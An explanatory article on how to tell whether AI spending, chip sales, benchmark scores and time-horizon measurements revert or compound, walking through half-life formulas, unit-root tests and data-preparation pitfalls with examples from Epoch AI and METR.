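# Cycle or compounding trend? How to classify AI investment and capability indicators

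## What it means for an indicator to revert or to compound

Governments, investors and researchers track artificial intelligence (AI) through indicators, which are quantities measured at regular intervals, such as company spending on data centres, the price of AI shares or the computation used to train a model. Some indicators have risen steeply and then fallen back. Funding and interest did so more than once in the twentieth century, and historians call the lean years that followed "AI winters". Other indicators have grown by a roughly constant factor every year.

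How steeply an indicator climbs is a poor guide to whether it will then fall, level off or keep growing, because a surge that fades and a surge that lasts can look the same for several years. They differ in the effect of a shock, meaning a disturbance that nobody could have predicted from the earlier values of the series. In some series a shock fades and the series goes back to where it was, while in others the shock stays and later growth builds on it.

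### The indicators

Capital spending is what companies spend on data centres, chips and other long-lived equipment in a quarter or a year. Share prices are what investors will pay for part of a company, so they depend on the profits investors expect as well as those the company already makes. Publicity is the attention AI receives, which analysts measure by counting news articles or web searches. Talent is the supply of people to the field, for instance the number of students who enrol in computing degrees.

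The remaining indicators describe the technology. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research institute Epoch AI updated in November 2026, the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. It improves when someone finds a better training method, even if the chips stay the same. A model has a time horizon of two hours if it succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

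The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score that Epoch AI computes from results on 41 benchmarks. Doing well on harder benchmarks raises the score more. The scale has no maximum, and its units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set them by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (2025).

### Mean reversion and half-life

Mean reversion is the tendency of a series to return to a usual level after a shock. The simplest model of it is

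x(t) = m + φ(x(t−1) − m) + e(t)

where x(t) is the value of the series in year t, m is the usual level, and e(t) is the shock in year t, which averages zero over time. The coefficient φ (phi) lies between 0 and 1. It is the share of last year's gap from the usual level that survives into this year.

Suppose the usual level is 100, φ is 0.8, and a shock has lifted the series to 150, or 50% above normal. With no further shocks the series stands at 140 a year later, then at 132, then at about 126. After ten years it is at 105. The half-life is the time in which half of the gap disappears, and for this model Wong (2017), in *Incorporating Relevant Multivariate Information for Characterizing Half-Life*, gives the formula

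half-life = ln 0.5 / ln φ

With φ = 0.8, the half-life is about 3.1 years. The formula works because the gap shrinks by the same proportion every year. In models with more than one lag, the effect of a shock can grow before it fades, or cross the halfway mark several times, in which case the half-life may have more than one solution, as Wong points out. Kilian and Zha (1999), in *Quantifying the Half-Life of Deviations from PPP*, avoid the ambiguity by counting the years until the effect falls below half and stays there.

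Economists had spent years testing whether shocks to exchange rates fade at all, which Kilian and Zha thought was the wrong question. One needs to know how fast a series reverts over the period that matters. A series with φ = 0.99 is mean-reverting, but its half-life is 69 years, and 95% of any gap remains after five years. For someone planning over five years, it might as well never revert. The speed of reversion is also hard to estimate. Economists commonly put the half-life for exchange rates at three to five years, but Kilian and Zha found only a 33% probability that the true figure lay in that range, even when they started from specialists' views.

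### Compounding and the random walk with drift

Compounding is growth by a roughly constant factor per year, building on whatever level the series has reached. The usual model is the random walk with drift, written in logarithms so that multiplication becomes addition:

log y(t) = log y(t−1) + g + e(t)

Here y(t) is the value of the series, g is the average yearly growth in logarithms (the drift), and e(t) is again the shock. A series that grows fivefold a year has g = ln 5, or about 1.61. Its doubling time is ln 2 / g, or about 5.2 months.

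To see what happens to a shock, apply the equation year after year, as MATILDA's *Deterministic versus stochastic trends*, a teaching article from Utrecht University, does line by line. The result is

log y(t) = log y(0) + g·t + e(1) + e(2) + … + e(t)

In a compounding series, every past shock keeps its full weight. A series that starts at 100 and grows by 10% a year reaches about 259 after ten years. If a shock lifts it by 50% at the start, it reaches about 389, which is still 50% higher. The gap never closes, so the shock has no half-life. Econometricians say that such a series has a unit root, meaning that the coefficient on its previous value is exactly 1. The usual tests for mean reversion check whether that value can be rejected. Setting φ to 1 in the mean-reversion equation cancels out the usual level m, so the series has no level to return to.

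Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, note that the price of coal, after inflation, has moved within a factor of about three over 150 years and shows no long-term trend. The price of solar modules, by contrast, shows a compounding decline, from $256 per watt in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 money) to $0.82 in 2013, a factor of roughly 2,330. Coal's flat record does not establish mean reversion, however, because the data are also consistent with a random walk without drift, in which shocks are permanent but happen to have roughly cancelled out.

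Permanent shocks also make forecasts worse with distance. Clements and Hendry (2000), in *Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models*, give the variance of the forecast error h years ahead as

hσ²(1 + h/T)

where σ² is the variance of one year's shock and T is the number of years of data behind the estimate of g. The h in front comes from the shocks that pile up between now and the forecast date. The term h/T comes from not knowing the growth rate exactly. With ten years of data, a forecast five years ahead has an error variance of 7.5σ², so the typical error is nearly three times the size of a typical yearly shock. Many AI series are no longer than that.

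### Fixed trends, explosions, ceilings and breaks

Steady growth can also come from a trend-stationary series, which grows but returns to a fixed trend line after a shock:

log y(t) = a + g·t + u(t)

where a is the starting point of the line and u(t) is a temporary departure from it. If u(t) is pure noise, a 50% jump in one year is gone the next. If u(t) follows the mean-reversion equation, the jump fades with a half-life. When a and g are known, the forecast error stays bounded however far ahead one looks.

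The trend-stationary series and the random walk with drift can be almost impossible to tell apart on a chart, but treating a random walk as trend-stationary can greatly understate the uncertainty in its growth rate. Clements and Hendry simulated random walks of 100 observations with average growth of 2.5% per period and fitted a straight trend line to each. The standard formula gave an uncertainty in the growth rate of 0.04 percentage points, but the estimates actually varied by 0.51 points, twelve times as much. Someone who draws a line through an AI series on a logarithmic chart and reads off a precise growth rate may be making this mistake. Farmer and Lafond chose the random walk for their 53 technologies because it forecast better on average, especially over short periods; most of their series were too short for a formal test to distinguish the two models.

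An explosive episode is a stretch in which the coefficient φ exceeds 1, so the series grows faster as it rises. With φ = 1.02, a gap of 50% widens to 51%, then to 52%, and doubles in 35 periods. *Explosive Behavior in the 1990s Nasdaq* (Phillips, Wu and Yu, 2007) used this definition to study the technology-heavy American share index, which rose from 329.80 in October 1990 to 5,048.62 in March 2000. The rise averaged about 34% a year, but that average doesn't make the index explosive, because a series compounding at a steady rate could have the same average. When a series is explosive in logarithms, its growth rate rises with its level. Analysts often read such an episode as a sign of a bubble, but Phillips and colleagues are more careful, since a change in the rate at which investors discount future profits can produce the same pattern.

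An S-curve starts out as exponential growth and then levels off at a ceiling. Its standard form is the logistic curve:

y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where L is the ceiling, k is the early growth rate and t₀ is the date at which the series reaches half of L. (The e here is the constant 2.718, not a shock.) At any moment the growth rate is k(1 − y/L). A series at a tenth of its ceiling therefore still grows at 90% of its original rate, and nothing in its early record gives the ceiling away. Benchmark scores are the clearest case in AI, since nobody can score above 100%. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, and Epoch AI fits a logistic curve to each, with the expected score rising and then flattening as a model's ECI goes up. The plateau in such a score belongs to the test, and capability can go on rising after it.

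Finally, a series can have a structural break, a lasting change in its level or growth rate. *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis* (Perron, 1989) showed that if a series returns to a trend line, but the line itself shifted once, standard tests cannot reject the hypothesis that every shock is permanent, however much data one has. After allowing for a drop in level at the crash of 1929 and slower growth after 1973, Perron concluded that fluctuations in most of the economic series were temporary. AI progress may also have had a break in slope. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared. The rate for models without reasoning is 6 points a year.

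| Type of series | What a one-off 50% rise does | What to forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-reverting | Fades, by half in each half-life | Return to the usual level |
| Random walk with drift | Stays, and later growth builds on it | Average growth from the latest value, with an error that widens each year |
| Trend-stationary | Fades | Return to the fixed trend line |
| Explosive episode | Gets larger | Ever faster growth until the episode ends, at a date the model does not supply |
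| S-curve | Brings the plateau nearer but leaves the ceiling where it was | Levelling off at the ceiling |
| Structural break | Lasts, if the rise is the break itself | A new level or slope; the old trend line misleads |

### Cycles are something else

Cyclical and mean-reverting series behave differently after a boom, though people often call any series that has boomed and crashed "cyclical" and expect it to return to normal. In *Putting the Cycle Back into Business Cycle Analysis*, Beaudry, Galizia and Portier (2018) call a series cyclical if a boom today predicts a bust later, with further booms and busts after that. After a boom in a simple mean-reverting series, the expected value falls gradually towards normal but not below it. A cycle doesn't need a fixed rhythm. Beaudry and colleagues find signs of one in American unemployment, hours worked and similar data, at intervals of roughly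 nine to ten years, with swings that vary in length and size.

A forecaster who believes AI investment is cyclical should expect spending to fall below its usual level after a boom, while one who believes in mean reversion should expect it only to drift back down to that level. A single boom and bust cannot show which forecaster is right. It could also come from a random walk, which has no usual level. Evidence for a usual level comes from repeated returns to roughly the same place, and few AI series are long enough to contain several such returns.

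### Growth rates, flows and stocks

A growth rate can revert while the level keeps rising. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was growing about sixfold a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the computing power sold per quarter at the start of 2023 is set to 1, it reaches 6 at the start of 2024, 15 at the start of 2025 and 37.5 at the start of 2026. Growth has slowed sharply, but the level has never fallen. Headlines about a "slowdown" in such a series refer to its growth rate.

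Fast years also raise the level of a series permanently, even if its growth rate later returns to average. Suppose that half of any deviation of log growth from its average carries over to the next year (φ = 0.5), and that in one year growth runs 20 log points above average. The excess is 10 points the next year, then 5, and so on, adding up to 40 points. The series ends up about 49% higher than it would otherwise have been, and it stays there.

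Whether an indicator appears to compound also depends on its units. ECI has risen by a constant number of points a year, which on its face is not compounding. But according to Epoch AI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon when the index was launched. If that still held, 14 points a year would mean 2.8 doublings a year, so the same progress would appear linear in ECI and exponential in the time horizon.

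The last distinction is between a flow, which is an amount per period, and a stock, which is what has accumulated. Chips sold in a year are a flow and chips installed are a stock. The two are linked by

S(t) = (1 − d)·S(t−1) + F(t)

where S is the stock, F is the year's flow of new chips and d is the share of old chips that drop out of use each year. In early 2026 Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the cumulative total sold at more than 15 million H100 equivalents, a unit based on one of Nvidia's AI chips. Take that as the stock and suppose, purely for illustration, that a tenth of it retires each year, and that sales are 8 million in one year and 4 million in the next. Sales have halved. The stock has gone from 15 million to 21.5 million and then to about 23.4 million. It would shrink only if sales fell below the number of chips retiring, here about 2.3 million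 a year.

A flow that reverts to a steady level can feed a stock that grows for years, until retirements catch up with additions. Capital spending is a flow, and the data centres it pays for are a stock. The stock also lags the flow, because chips may take additional time after delivery to be installed and brought online, as Epoch AI notes. Working compute can therefore keep rising for some time after orders begin to drop.

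## Choosing and preparing the series

Before classifying an indicator, an analyst has to decide which observations to include, what units to use, what date to start from, and how to handle changes in the method of measurement. Any of these choices can determine the classification before the analyst runs a statistical test. Some produce a series that cannot fall, others produce one that has to level off, and a few can double the apparent growth rate.

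### Records only

Charts of AI progress often plot only the best model so far. The ECI trend of 14 points a year, for example, follows the best score at each date. Suppose five successive models score 10, 14, 12, 9 and 15. A chart of every model rises, falls for two releases and recovers. A chart of the best score so far shows 10, 14, 14, 14 and 15, and it would show the same values however far the third and fourth scores had fallen.

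A record series can pause, so it may still drift back to a rising trend line after an early jump. But it can never return to a lower level, so a test that finds no such return reflects only how the series was built.

Records also rise by chance. If scores vary randomly around a constant level, the nth model has a one-in-n chance of beating all the earlier ones. Counting the first model as a record, the expected number of records after n models is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, or 2.3 for five models and 5.2 for a hundred. The record score would therefore rise less and less often even in a field making no progress, and an analyst could mistake this for real growth that has begun to slow.

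The remedy is to collect every release, including weak ones, and to plot a typical score, such as the median of the models released in each half-year, beside the record. Published data sets often lack the weak models. When METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that measures time horizons, revised its tasks in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because some of the others had been far from the frontier when they came out. Frontier models can be missing too, since METR lacks the capacity to test every release, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns readers not to treat its data as a complete record of the most capable models.

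### Ceilings

A score capped at 100% must eventually level off, even if ability keeps growing at the same rate. If ability rises by one unit a year and the score is a logistic function of ability, a score that starts at 50% goes to 73%, 88%, 95% and 98% over the next four years. The yearly gain shrinks from 23 points to 3. Converting each score p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), gives about 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, which recovers the steady rise in ability.

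Log-odds are less useful near the top of the scale, where a few answers can shift the value a lot. On a 200-question test, going from 98% to 99% takes two more correct answers but raises the log-odds by 0.7. It is safer to end the series before scores reach the ceiling and continue it on a harder test, with some models taking both.

Time horizons have no stated maximum, but none of METR's tasks takes a person more than 30 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the task set as nearly saturated, and in May METR marked every measurement above 16 hours as unreliable. Near this limit the estimates become erratic instead of levelling off. METR fits a falling logistic curve to each model's success rate against task length, and the time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. When a model fails few of the long tasks, there is little evidence to determine that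 length, and results on the short tasks start to shift it.

METR demonstrated the problem by altering the results of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026. It counted every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success, which can only improve the model's record, yet the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, so it fell to 50% success at a longer task length. The choice of tasks had a larger effect. Excluding the tasks METR has made public lowered the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because it removed the model's strong results on five machine-learning tasks. METR did not think the model had memorised them, and attributed the drop to how much a handful of tasks can affect the result.

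Ajeya Cotra of METR reported a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the same model. The tasks barely distinguish between levels of capability in this range, as Cotra explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). An analyst should enter such a measurement as a lower bound, here roughly five hours, rather than as a point on the line.

### The question of scale

Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about twelve. Measured in hours, that gain is larger than all earlier AI progress combined, but it amounts to 1.3 doublings, compared with more than six from GPT-4 (four minutes) to Opus 4.5.

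The choice of unit can also change a test's result. A horizon that exactly doubles every year follows x(t) = 2x(t−1), so in raw hours the coefficient φ is 2 and a test for an explosive episode will detect one. In logarithms, the same series is a straight line with a unit root, and its growth rate is constant.

Perhaps no unit is the right one. To show that capability is speeding up, one needs a scale on which each step means the same amount of improvement, and critics argue that no current measure provides this. The spacing of ECI points depends on an assumption that scores on every benchmark follow the same logistic curve, and a different curve could stretch some gaps and squeeze others. Time horizons use a real unit, human time, but if the time people need grows exponentially as tasks get harder for them, steady gains in AI ability will appear as exponential growth in hours. That growth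 would then reflect how long people take on harder tasks and would be weak evidence of how fast AI is improving.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested part of this argument on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI from which systems solved it, without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time humans need. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so the jump from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold and look equal on a logarithmic chart. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly in line with the logarithm of time. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted their ability estimates directly, the result was almost identical to METR's chart. That supports using the logarithm, but only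 for ability at these software tasks, and they see no reason why longer tasks should follow the same relationship.

Changing the unit doesn't affect whether a series fell, set a new record or returned to its old level, as long as the models stay in the same order, but it can change whether growth looks exponential, accelerating or levelling off. An analyst should therefore run the test in at least two units and keep only a classification that holds in all of them, or choose one unit for a practical reason and state that reason. For example, hours suit a manager who wants to know how long a job to hand over to a model.

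### Money

Companies report capital spending in current dollars, so its growth partly reflects inflation and the growth of the whole economy. If spending rises by 5% a year while prices rise by 3% and real output by 2%, then after ten years spending of 100 becomes 163 in current dollars and 121 after inflation. Both of these series compound, but spending stays roughly flat as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what the economy produces in a year.

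Inflation can also hide a trend. The solar modules that Farmer and Lafond tracked became about 310 times cheaper in current dollars, but the inflation-adjusted fall was much larger.

Inflation-adjusted dollars are useful for measuring how much purchasing power companies are giving up. Spending as a share of GDP is useful for judging whether a boom is large by historical standards and whether it can last. Because a share cannot exceed 100%, spending cannot outgrow the economy forever, but this limit can't be used to predict when its growth will slow.

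Running totals cause the same trouble as records. Spending of 10, 20, 30, 15 and 5 in successive years gives totals of 10, 30, 60, 75 and 80, which keep rising while yearly spending falls. The yearly flow is therefore the right series for testing whether investment reverts. The right measure of existing capacity is the stock after retirements, because cumulative sales still include chips that no longer run.

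### When the measuring instrument changes

Time Horizon 1.1, METR's January 2026 revision, expanded the task set from 170 to 228 by adding 73 tasks and removing 15. METR also changed 53 tasks and moved its tests to different software. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

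The horizons of older models fell and those of newer models rose. Two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5 gained 55% and Claude Opus 4.5 gained 11%. This tilted the trend:

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Yearly growth, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
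| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

In the top row, the long trend on the "new" tasks starts with three results from the old ones, because METR did not re-test GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. METR points out that the new doubling time since 2023 lies within the old confidence interval, but this is not very reassuring, because that interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks and most of the 228 were carried over. METR attributes the difference between the two estimates to the added tasks coming from a slightly different range of difficulty, which means that the two versions measure slightly different things.

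METR corrected its fitting procedure on 3 March 2026. The procedure had contained a penalty that made every success curve too shallow, which lowered the estimated horizons of weak models and raised those of strong ones. Removing the penalty cut recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. The 89-day figure predates this correction.

An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the whole line up or down on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. Only errors that differ between weak and strong models change the doubling time. This explains the main result of *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), which reanalysed the trend to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. A plausible systematic error moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time shifted by less than 10% in every variation. ErnestScribbler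 could not test for one bias that might matter more. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks would look too short compared with the easier ones, and the doubling time would be wrong.

When an instrument changes, the remedy is to measure some of the same things with both versions. METR ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and the new software, and found that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software. That comparison separates the effect of the software from the effect of the tasks. Without such a comparison, an analyst should estimate the trend separately before and after the change and record the date they downloaded the data.

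Sometimes no overlap is possible, as with counts of papers on arXiv, a server where scientists post papers before peer review. Researchers often use these counts as a sign of activity in a field. Boboris (2026) announced in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that from 1 October 2026 nobody could submit more than two papers a month. Monthly submissions had doubled from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then almost doubled again to 40,363 two years later. Avasthi (2026) reports that submissions in arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold over those two years, and that rejected papers count towards the limit.

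Submissions still reached a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The cap may have had an effect anyway, because nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it. The limit applies only to the person who submits, not to every author, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by taking turns submitting. That would raise the count of distinct submitters without any increase in research, while a count of distinct authors would be less affected.

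An earlier break came about a year before the cap, when arXiv began to require peer review for review articles and position papers in computer science before it would post them. According to the news site The Decoder, arXiv had never officially accepted these types of paper, but moderators used to let them in at their discretion. An analyst should therefore allow for a structural break at each date, or end the series before the cap. Neither step corrects for a slower change, which is that a paper now takes less human work than it did in 2016 because AI tools have made writing easier.

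### Start date and window

The doubling times in the table depend more on the start date than on the tasks. Switching to the new tasks cuts the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. With the new tasks, moving the start date from 2019 to 2024 cuts it from 196 days to 89. For a model with a five-hour horizon, a 196-day doubling time implies an 18-hour horizon a year later, while an 89-day doubling time implies 86 hours.

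Cotra faced this choice in January 2026. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 because recent progress might have been faster. Within weeks Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and by March Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative.

A short window can be right if there is a reason for the recent change and a view on how long it will last. *METR Time Horizons* estimated growth at about tenfold a year, up from roughly threefold before 2024, and forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) still reported fast progress in the skills that matter for AI research, and noted that they were becoming harder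 to measure.

Single-year windows are harder to defend because each yearly figure rests on a handful of models, and one strong release can change it substantially. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time on the old tasks at about 135 days for 2025 so far, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically.

When a series booms and crashes, a window that opens at a low point and closes at a peak overstates long-run growth. The Nasdaq's 34% a year came from such a window. An analyst should fix the window before looking at the results, or publish the estimate for every possible start date. Picking the start by eye, where the line seems to bend, makes almost any bend look significant.

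### Checklist

| Choice | What it can distort | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Best model so far | The series cannot fall, so it cannot revert to a lower level | Include every release and plot the median beside the record |
| Score out of 100% | Growth levels off whatever capability does | Use log-odds, and move to a harder, overlapping test before the ceiling |
| Test with a longest task | Estimates near the limit become erratic | Enter them as lower bounds |
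| Unit of capability | One data set can look steady or explosive | Test in two units and keep what holds in both |
| Current dollars | Inflation and economic growth add a trend | Adjust for inflation or use the share of GDP, depending on the question |
| Running total | A collapse in spending disappears | Use the yearly flow, or the stock after retirements |
| New tasks, software or rules | The level or slope shifts for no real reason | Measure some items both ways, or mark a break |
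| Start date | The growth rate can more than double | Fix the window in advance or show every start date |

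## Testing whether a series returns to a level

Once the series is clean, an analyst can test whether its shocks fade. The three standard econometric tools are the Dickey–Fuller test, the KPSS test and the variance ratio. Each starts from an assumption about the series, which the analyst keeps unless there is strong evidence against it. A short series rarely provides such evidence, so the result can depend on the starting assumption.

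### The Dickey–Fuller test

Dickey and Fuller (1979) begin with a unit root, meaning that every shock is permanent, and look for evidence against it. Take the mean-reversion equation and subtract last year's value from both sides:

x(t) − x(t−1) = a + (φ − 1)·x(t−1) + e(t)

The left side is this year's change, and a is a constant equal to m(1 − φ). If the series returns to a usual level, φ − 1 is negative, because a high value last year tends to be followed by a fall. If the series has a unit root, φ − 1 is zero and last year's value does not help predict the change. The analyst estimates φ − 1 by regression and divides the estimate by its standard error, which measures how far such an estimate typically is from the true value. The result is the Dickey–Fuller statistic, and a strongly negative value is evidence of reversion.

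In an ordinary regression, a statistic of −1.65 would be significant at the 5% level. This test needs a stricter threshold because a regression on a short stretch of a random walk tends to show a pull towards the average of that stretch, even though none exists. *Critical Values for Cointegration Tests* (MacKinnon, 2010) gives a formula for the threshold at any sample size, set so that a series with a unit root produces a statistic below it only 5% of the time. The threshold is −2.96 for 30 observations and −2.86 for a very long series.

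Before running the regression, the analyst has to decide whether to add a trend term, b·t. Without it, the test compares a unit root with a return to a fixed level, which suits capital spending as a share of GDP. Adding it changes the alternative to a return to a rising line, which suits the logarithm of training compute, and makes the threshold for 30 observations stricter, at −3.57. Rejecting a unit root in the version with a trend means that departures from the line fade, not that growth will stop. If the analyst leaves the trend out for a steadily growing series, the test will usually fail to reject a unit root, even if the series stays close to its trend line.

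The regression also assumes that each period's shock is unrelated to the one before. But a company that starts building a data centre keeps paying for it over several quarters, so a surge in spending in one quarter continues into the next. The usual remedy is to add the previous few changes in the series to the right side of the equation, which makes it an "augmented" Dickey–Fuller test. Each added term uses up some of the data.

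A quicker check, which needs no regression, is to draw a line from the first observation to the last and count how often the series crosses it. A series that keeps returning to the line crosses it often. A rule of thumb is to reject a unit root if there are more crossings than twice the square root of the number of observations, or about 14 for 50 observations. Murphy (1996), in *Geary's Count of Sign Changes as a Test of Unit Roots*, simulated this check and found it much weaker than the Dickey–Fuller test. With 100 observations and φ at 0.8, it detected reversion 40% of the time, compared with 88% for the Dickey–Fuller test, so it can help in reading a chart but can't replace that test.

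### The KPSS test

When the Dickey–Fuller test fails to reject, the series may have a unit root, or there may be too little data to tell. To separate the two cases, Kwiatkowski, Phillips and colleagues (1992), in *Testing the null hypothesis of stationarity*, reversed the burden of proof. Their test, which takes its name from its four authors' initials, begins with a series that returns to a level and looks for evidence of a unit root. It treats the series as the sum of two parts:

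x(t) = r(t) + u(t), with r(t) = r(t−1) + v(t)

Here u(t) is a temporary departure, while r(t) is a random walk whose shocks, v(t), are permanent. The starting assumption is that v(t) is always zero, so that r(t) never moves and is simply the usual level. To test this, the analyst subtracts the average of the series from each observation and keeps a running total S(t) of the differences. The statistic is

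KPSS = [S(1)² + S(2)² + … + S(T)²] / (T²·s²)

where T is the number of observations and s² is the variance of the differences, with an adjustment described below.

Suppose six observations differ from their average by +1, −1, +1, −1, +1 and −1. The running total goes 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, and the statistic is 3/36, or 0.08. If the same numbers come in the order +1, +1, +1, −1, −1, −1, the running total goes 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0, and the statistic is 19/36, or 0.53. Values above the threshold of 0.463 count against a stable level. Six observations are far too few for a real test, but the example shows that the statistic is larger when a series spends long spells on one side of its average. For a series with a trend, the analyst measures differences from a fitted line, and the threshold is about 0.148.

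These thresholds strictly apply only to very long series. The *kpsstest* software (Kagalwala, 2022) calculates thresholds for series of any length from 10 to 400 observations.

The adjustment to s² is the test's weak point. A series with φ at 0.85 also spends long spells on one side of its average, although it does revert, so the formula has to allow for some temporary persistence, and the analyst chooses how many periods. In simulations, Amano and van Norden (1992, *Unit Root Tests and the Burden of Proof*) found that the test often rejected a stable level for series that had one when the allowance was short, and missed many true unit roots when it was long. Kagalwala recommends a version that sets the allowance from the data, because it gives fewer false rejections in small samples.

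### When the two tests agree or conflict

Running both tests gives four possible results:

| | KPSS does not reject a stable level | KPSS rejects a stable level |
|---|---|---|
| **Dickey–Fuller rejects a unit root** | The series returns to its level | The tests conflict, so suspect a wrong model, such as a missed break |
| **Dickey–Fuller does not reject a unit root** | The data cannot settle the question | The series has a unit root |

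If both tests include a trend, "level" in the table means the trend line. The two inconclusive results are common. Kwiatkowski and colleagues applied both tests to economic series, and for a number of these series neither test could reject its starting assumption. They suggested that economists had often found unit roots simply because the data held little information.

Amano and van Norden measured what pairing the tests gains and loses, using Phillips–Perron, a close relative of Dickey–Fuller. In one simulation the series did revert, with φ at 0.85 and half of each shock carrying over into the next period. With 50 observations, Phillips–Perron alone failed to reject a unit root 92% of the time, so an analyst who read that result as proof of permanent shocks would nearly always be wrong. Requiring KPSS to agree cut the wrong verdicts from 92% to 29% of trials, and the other 63% were classified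 as "cannot settle".

Using both tests also reduced the opposite error, which is calling a series mean-reverting when it isn't. Amano and van Norden simulated a series in which 80% of each shock reversed in the next period and the rest was permanent. With 100 observations, the Phillips–Perron test alone wrongly called the series mean-reverting 99% of the time, compared with 28% for the two tests together. But the pair also reached fewer correct conclusions. In small samples, when the tests allowed for persistence over many periods, the pair identified just under half of the true unit roots.

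### The variance ratio

Many series combine a permanent part with a temporary one, so it can be more useful to ask how large each part is. The variance ratio compares changes over k years with changes over one year:

VR(k) = variance of k-year changes / (k × variance of one-year changes)

The starting assumption is a random walk, in which each year's change is unrelated to the last. A ten-year change then has ten times the variance of a one-year change, and the variance ratio is 1. If the series reverts to a level, later changes undo earlier ones and the ratio falls below 1. For the simple mean-reverting model, it equals (1 − φᵏ) / (k(1 − φ)) over k years. With φ at 0.8, that gives 0.67 over five years, 0.45 over ten and 0.25 over twenty. If growth has momentum, so that fast years tend to follow fast years, the ratio rises above 1.

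Cochrane (1988), in *How Big Is the Random Walk in GNP?*, applied this measure to US output and found little long-term persistence, although earlier work had found a great deal. The earlier researchers had chosen models that predicted output well one step ahead, but such models can miss reversion that takes many years to show. Cochrane later wrote that a subsequent paper better answered the question about output, but still stood by the warning about short-run models. That warning applies to anyone who fits a model to a few quarters of capital spending and uses it to forecast five years ahead.

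Poterba and Summers (1988), in *Mean Reversion in Stock Prices*, examined stock returns in the United States back to 1871 and in 17 other countries. Gains tended to continue over short periods and reverse over longer ones, but Poterba and Summers could not reject a random walk at the usual 5% level.

Their simulations used 25,000 artificial series of 720 monthly returns (60 years), each with a temporary component that had a half-life of 2.9 years. When that component caused three-quarters of the variation in returns, the variance-ratio test missed it at least 81% of the time. When it caused one-quarter, the test missed it about 93% of the time. Even the best possible test, which requires knowing the true model in advance, missed the stronger component 76% of the time.

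The variance ratio is also biased, especially in short series. The average change is estimated from the same data, which makes changes look as if they partly cancel out. Poterba and Summers correct for this by dividing by the average ratio for a random walk of the same length. For 30 yearly changes and a ten-year horizon, their formula gives an expected ratio of about 0.66 for a random walk, which an analyst who skipped the correction would mistake for reversion.

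*The Size and Power of the Variance Ratio Test in Finite Samples* found that the variance ratio test is less likely than the Dickey–Fuller test to wrongly reject a random walk when the size of shocks varies over time, as it does in share prices.

### How one break can hide reversion

Nelson and Plosser (1982) brought unit roots into mainstream economics. They applied the Dickey–Fuller test to 14 annual US series, including output, employment, prices and wages, and could not reject a unit root for most of them. If output did have a unit root, a recession would lower it permanently, whereas economists had usually assumed that output returned to its trend.

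Perron blamed a single shift in an otherwise stable trend, which can look like a unit root. Suppose a series is pure noise around a level, so that every shock vanishes within a year and φ is 0. Halfway through the record, the level drops by four times the standard deviation of the noise. If an analyst fits a single level to the whole record, the series will be mostly above it in the first half and mostly below it in the second. The estimated φ will be about 0.8, because the shift accounts for four-fifths of the variance and looks like persistence. With 30 observations, the Dickey–Fuller test would usually not reject a unit root. If the drop is ten times the standard deviation, the estimated φ is about 0.96.

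To correct the problem, Perron added terms for the break to the regression and worked out new thresholds. The terms allow the level to shift at a given date, the slope to change, or both. After allowing for the 1929 crash, he could reject a unit root in 11 of Nelson and Plosser's 14 series.

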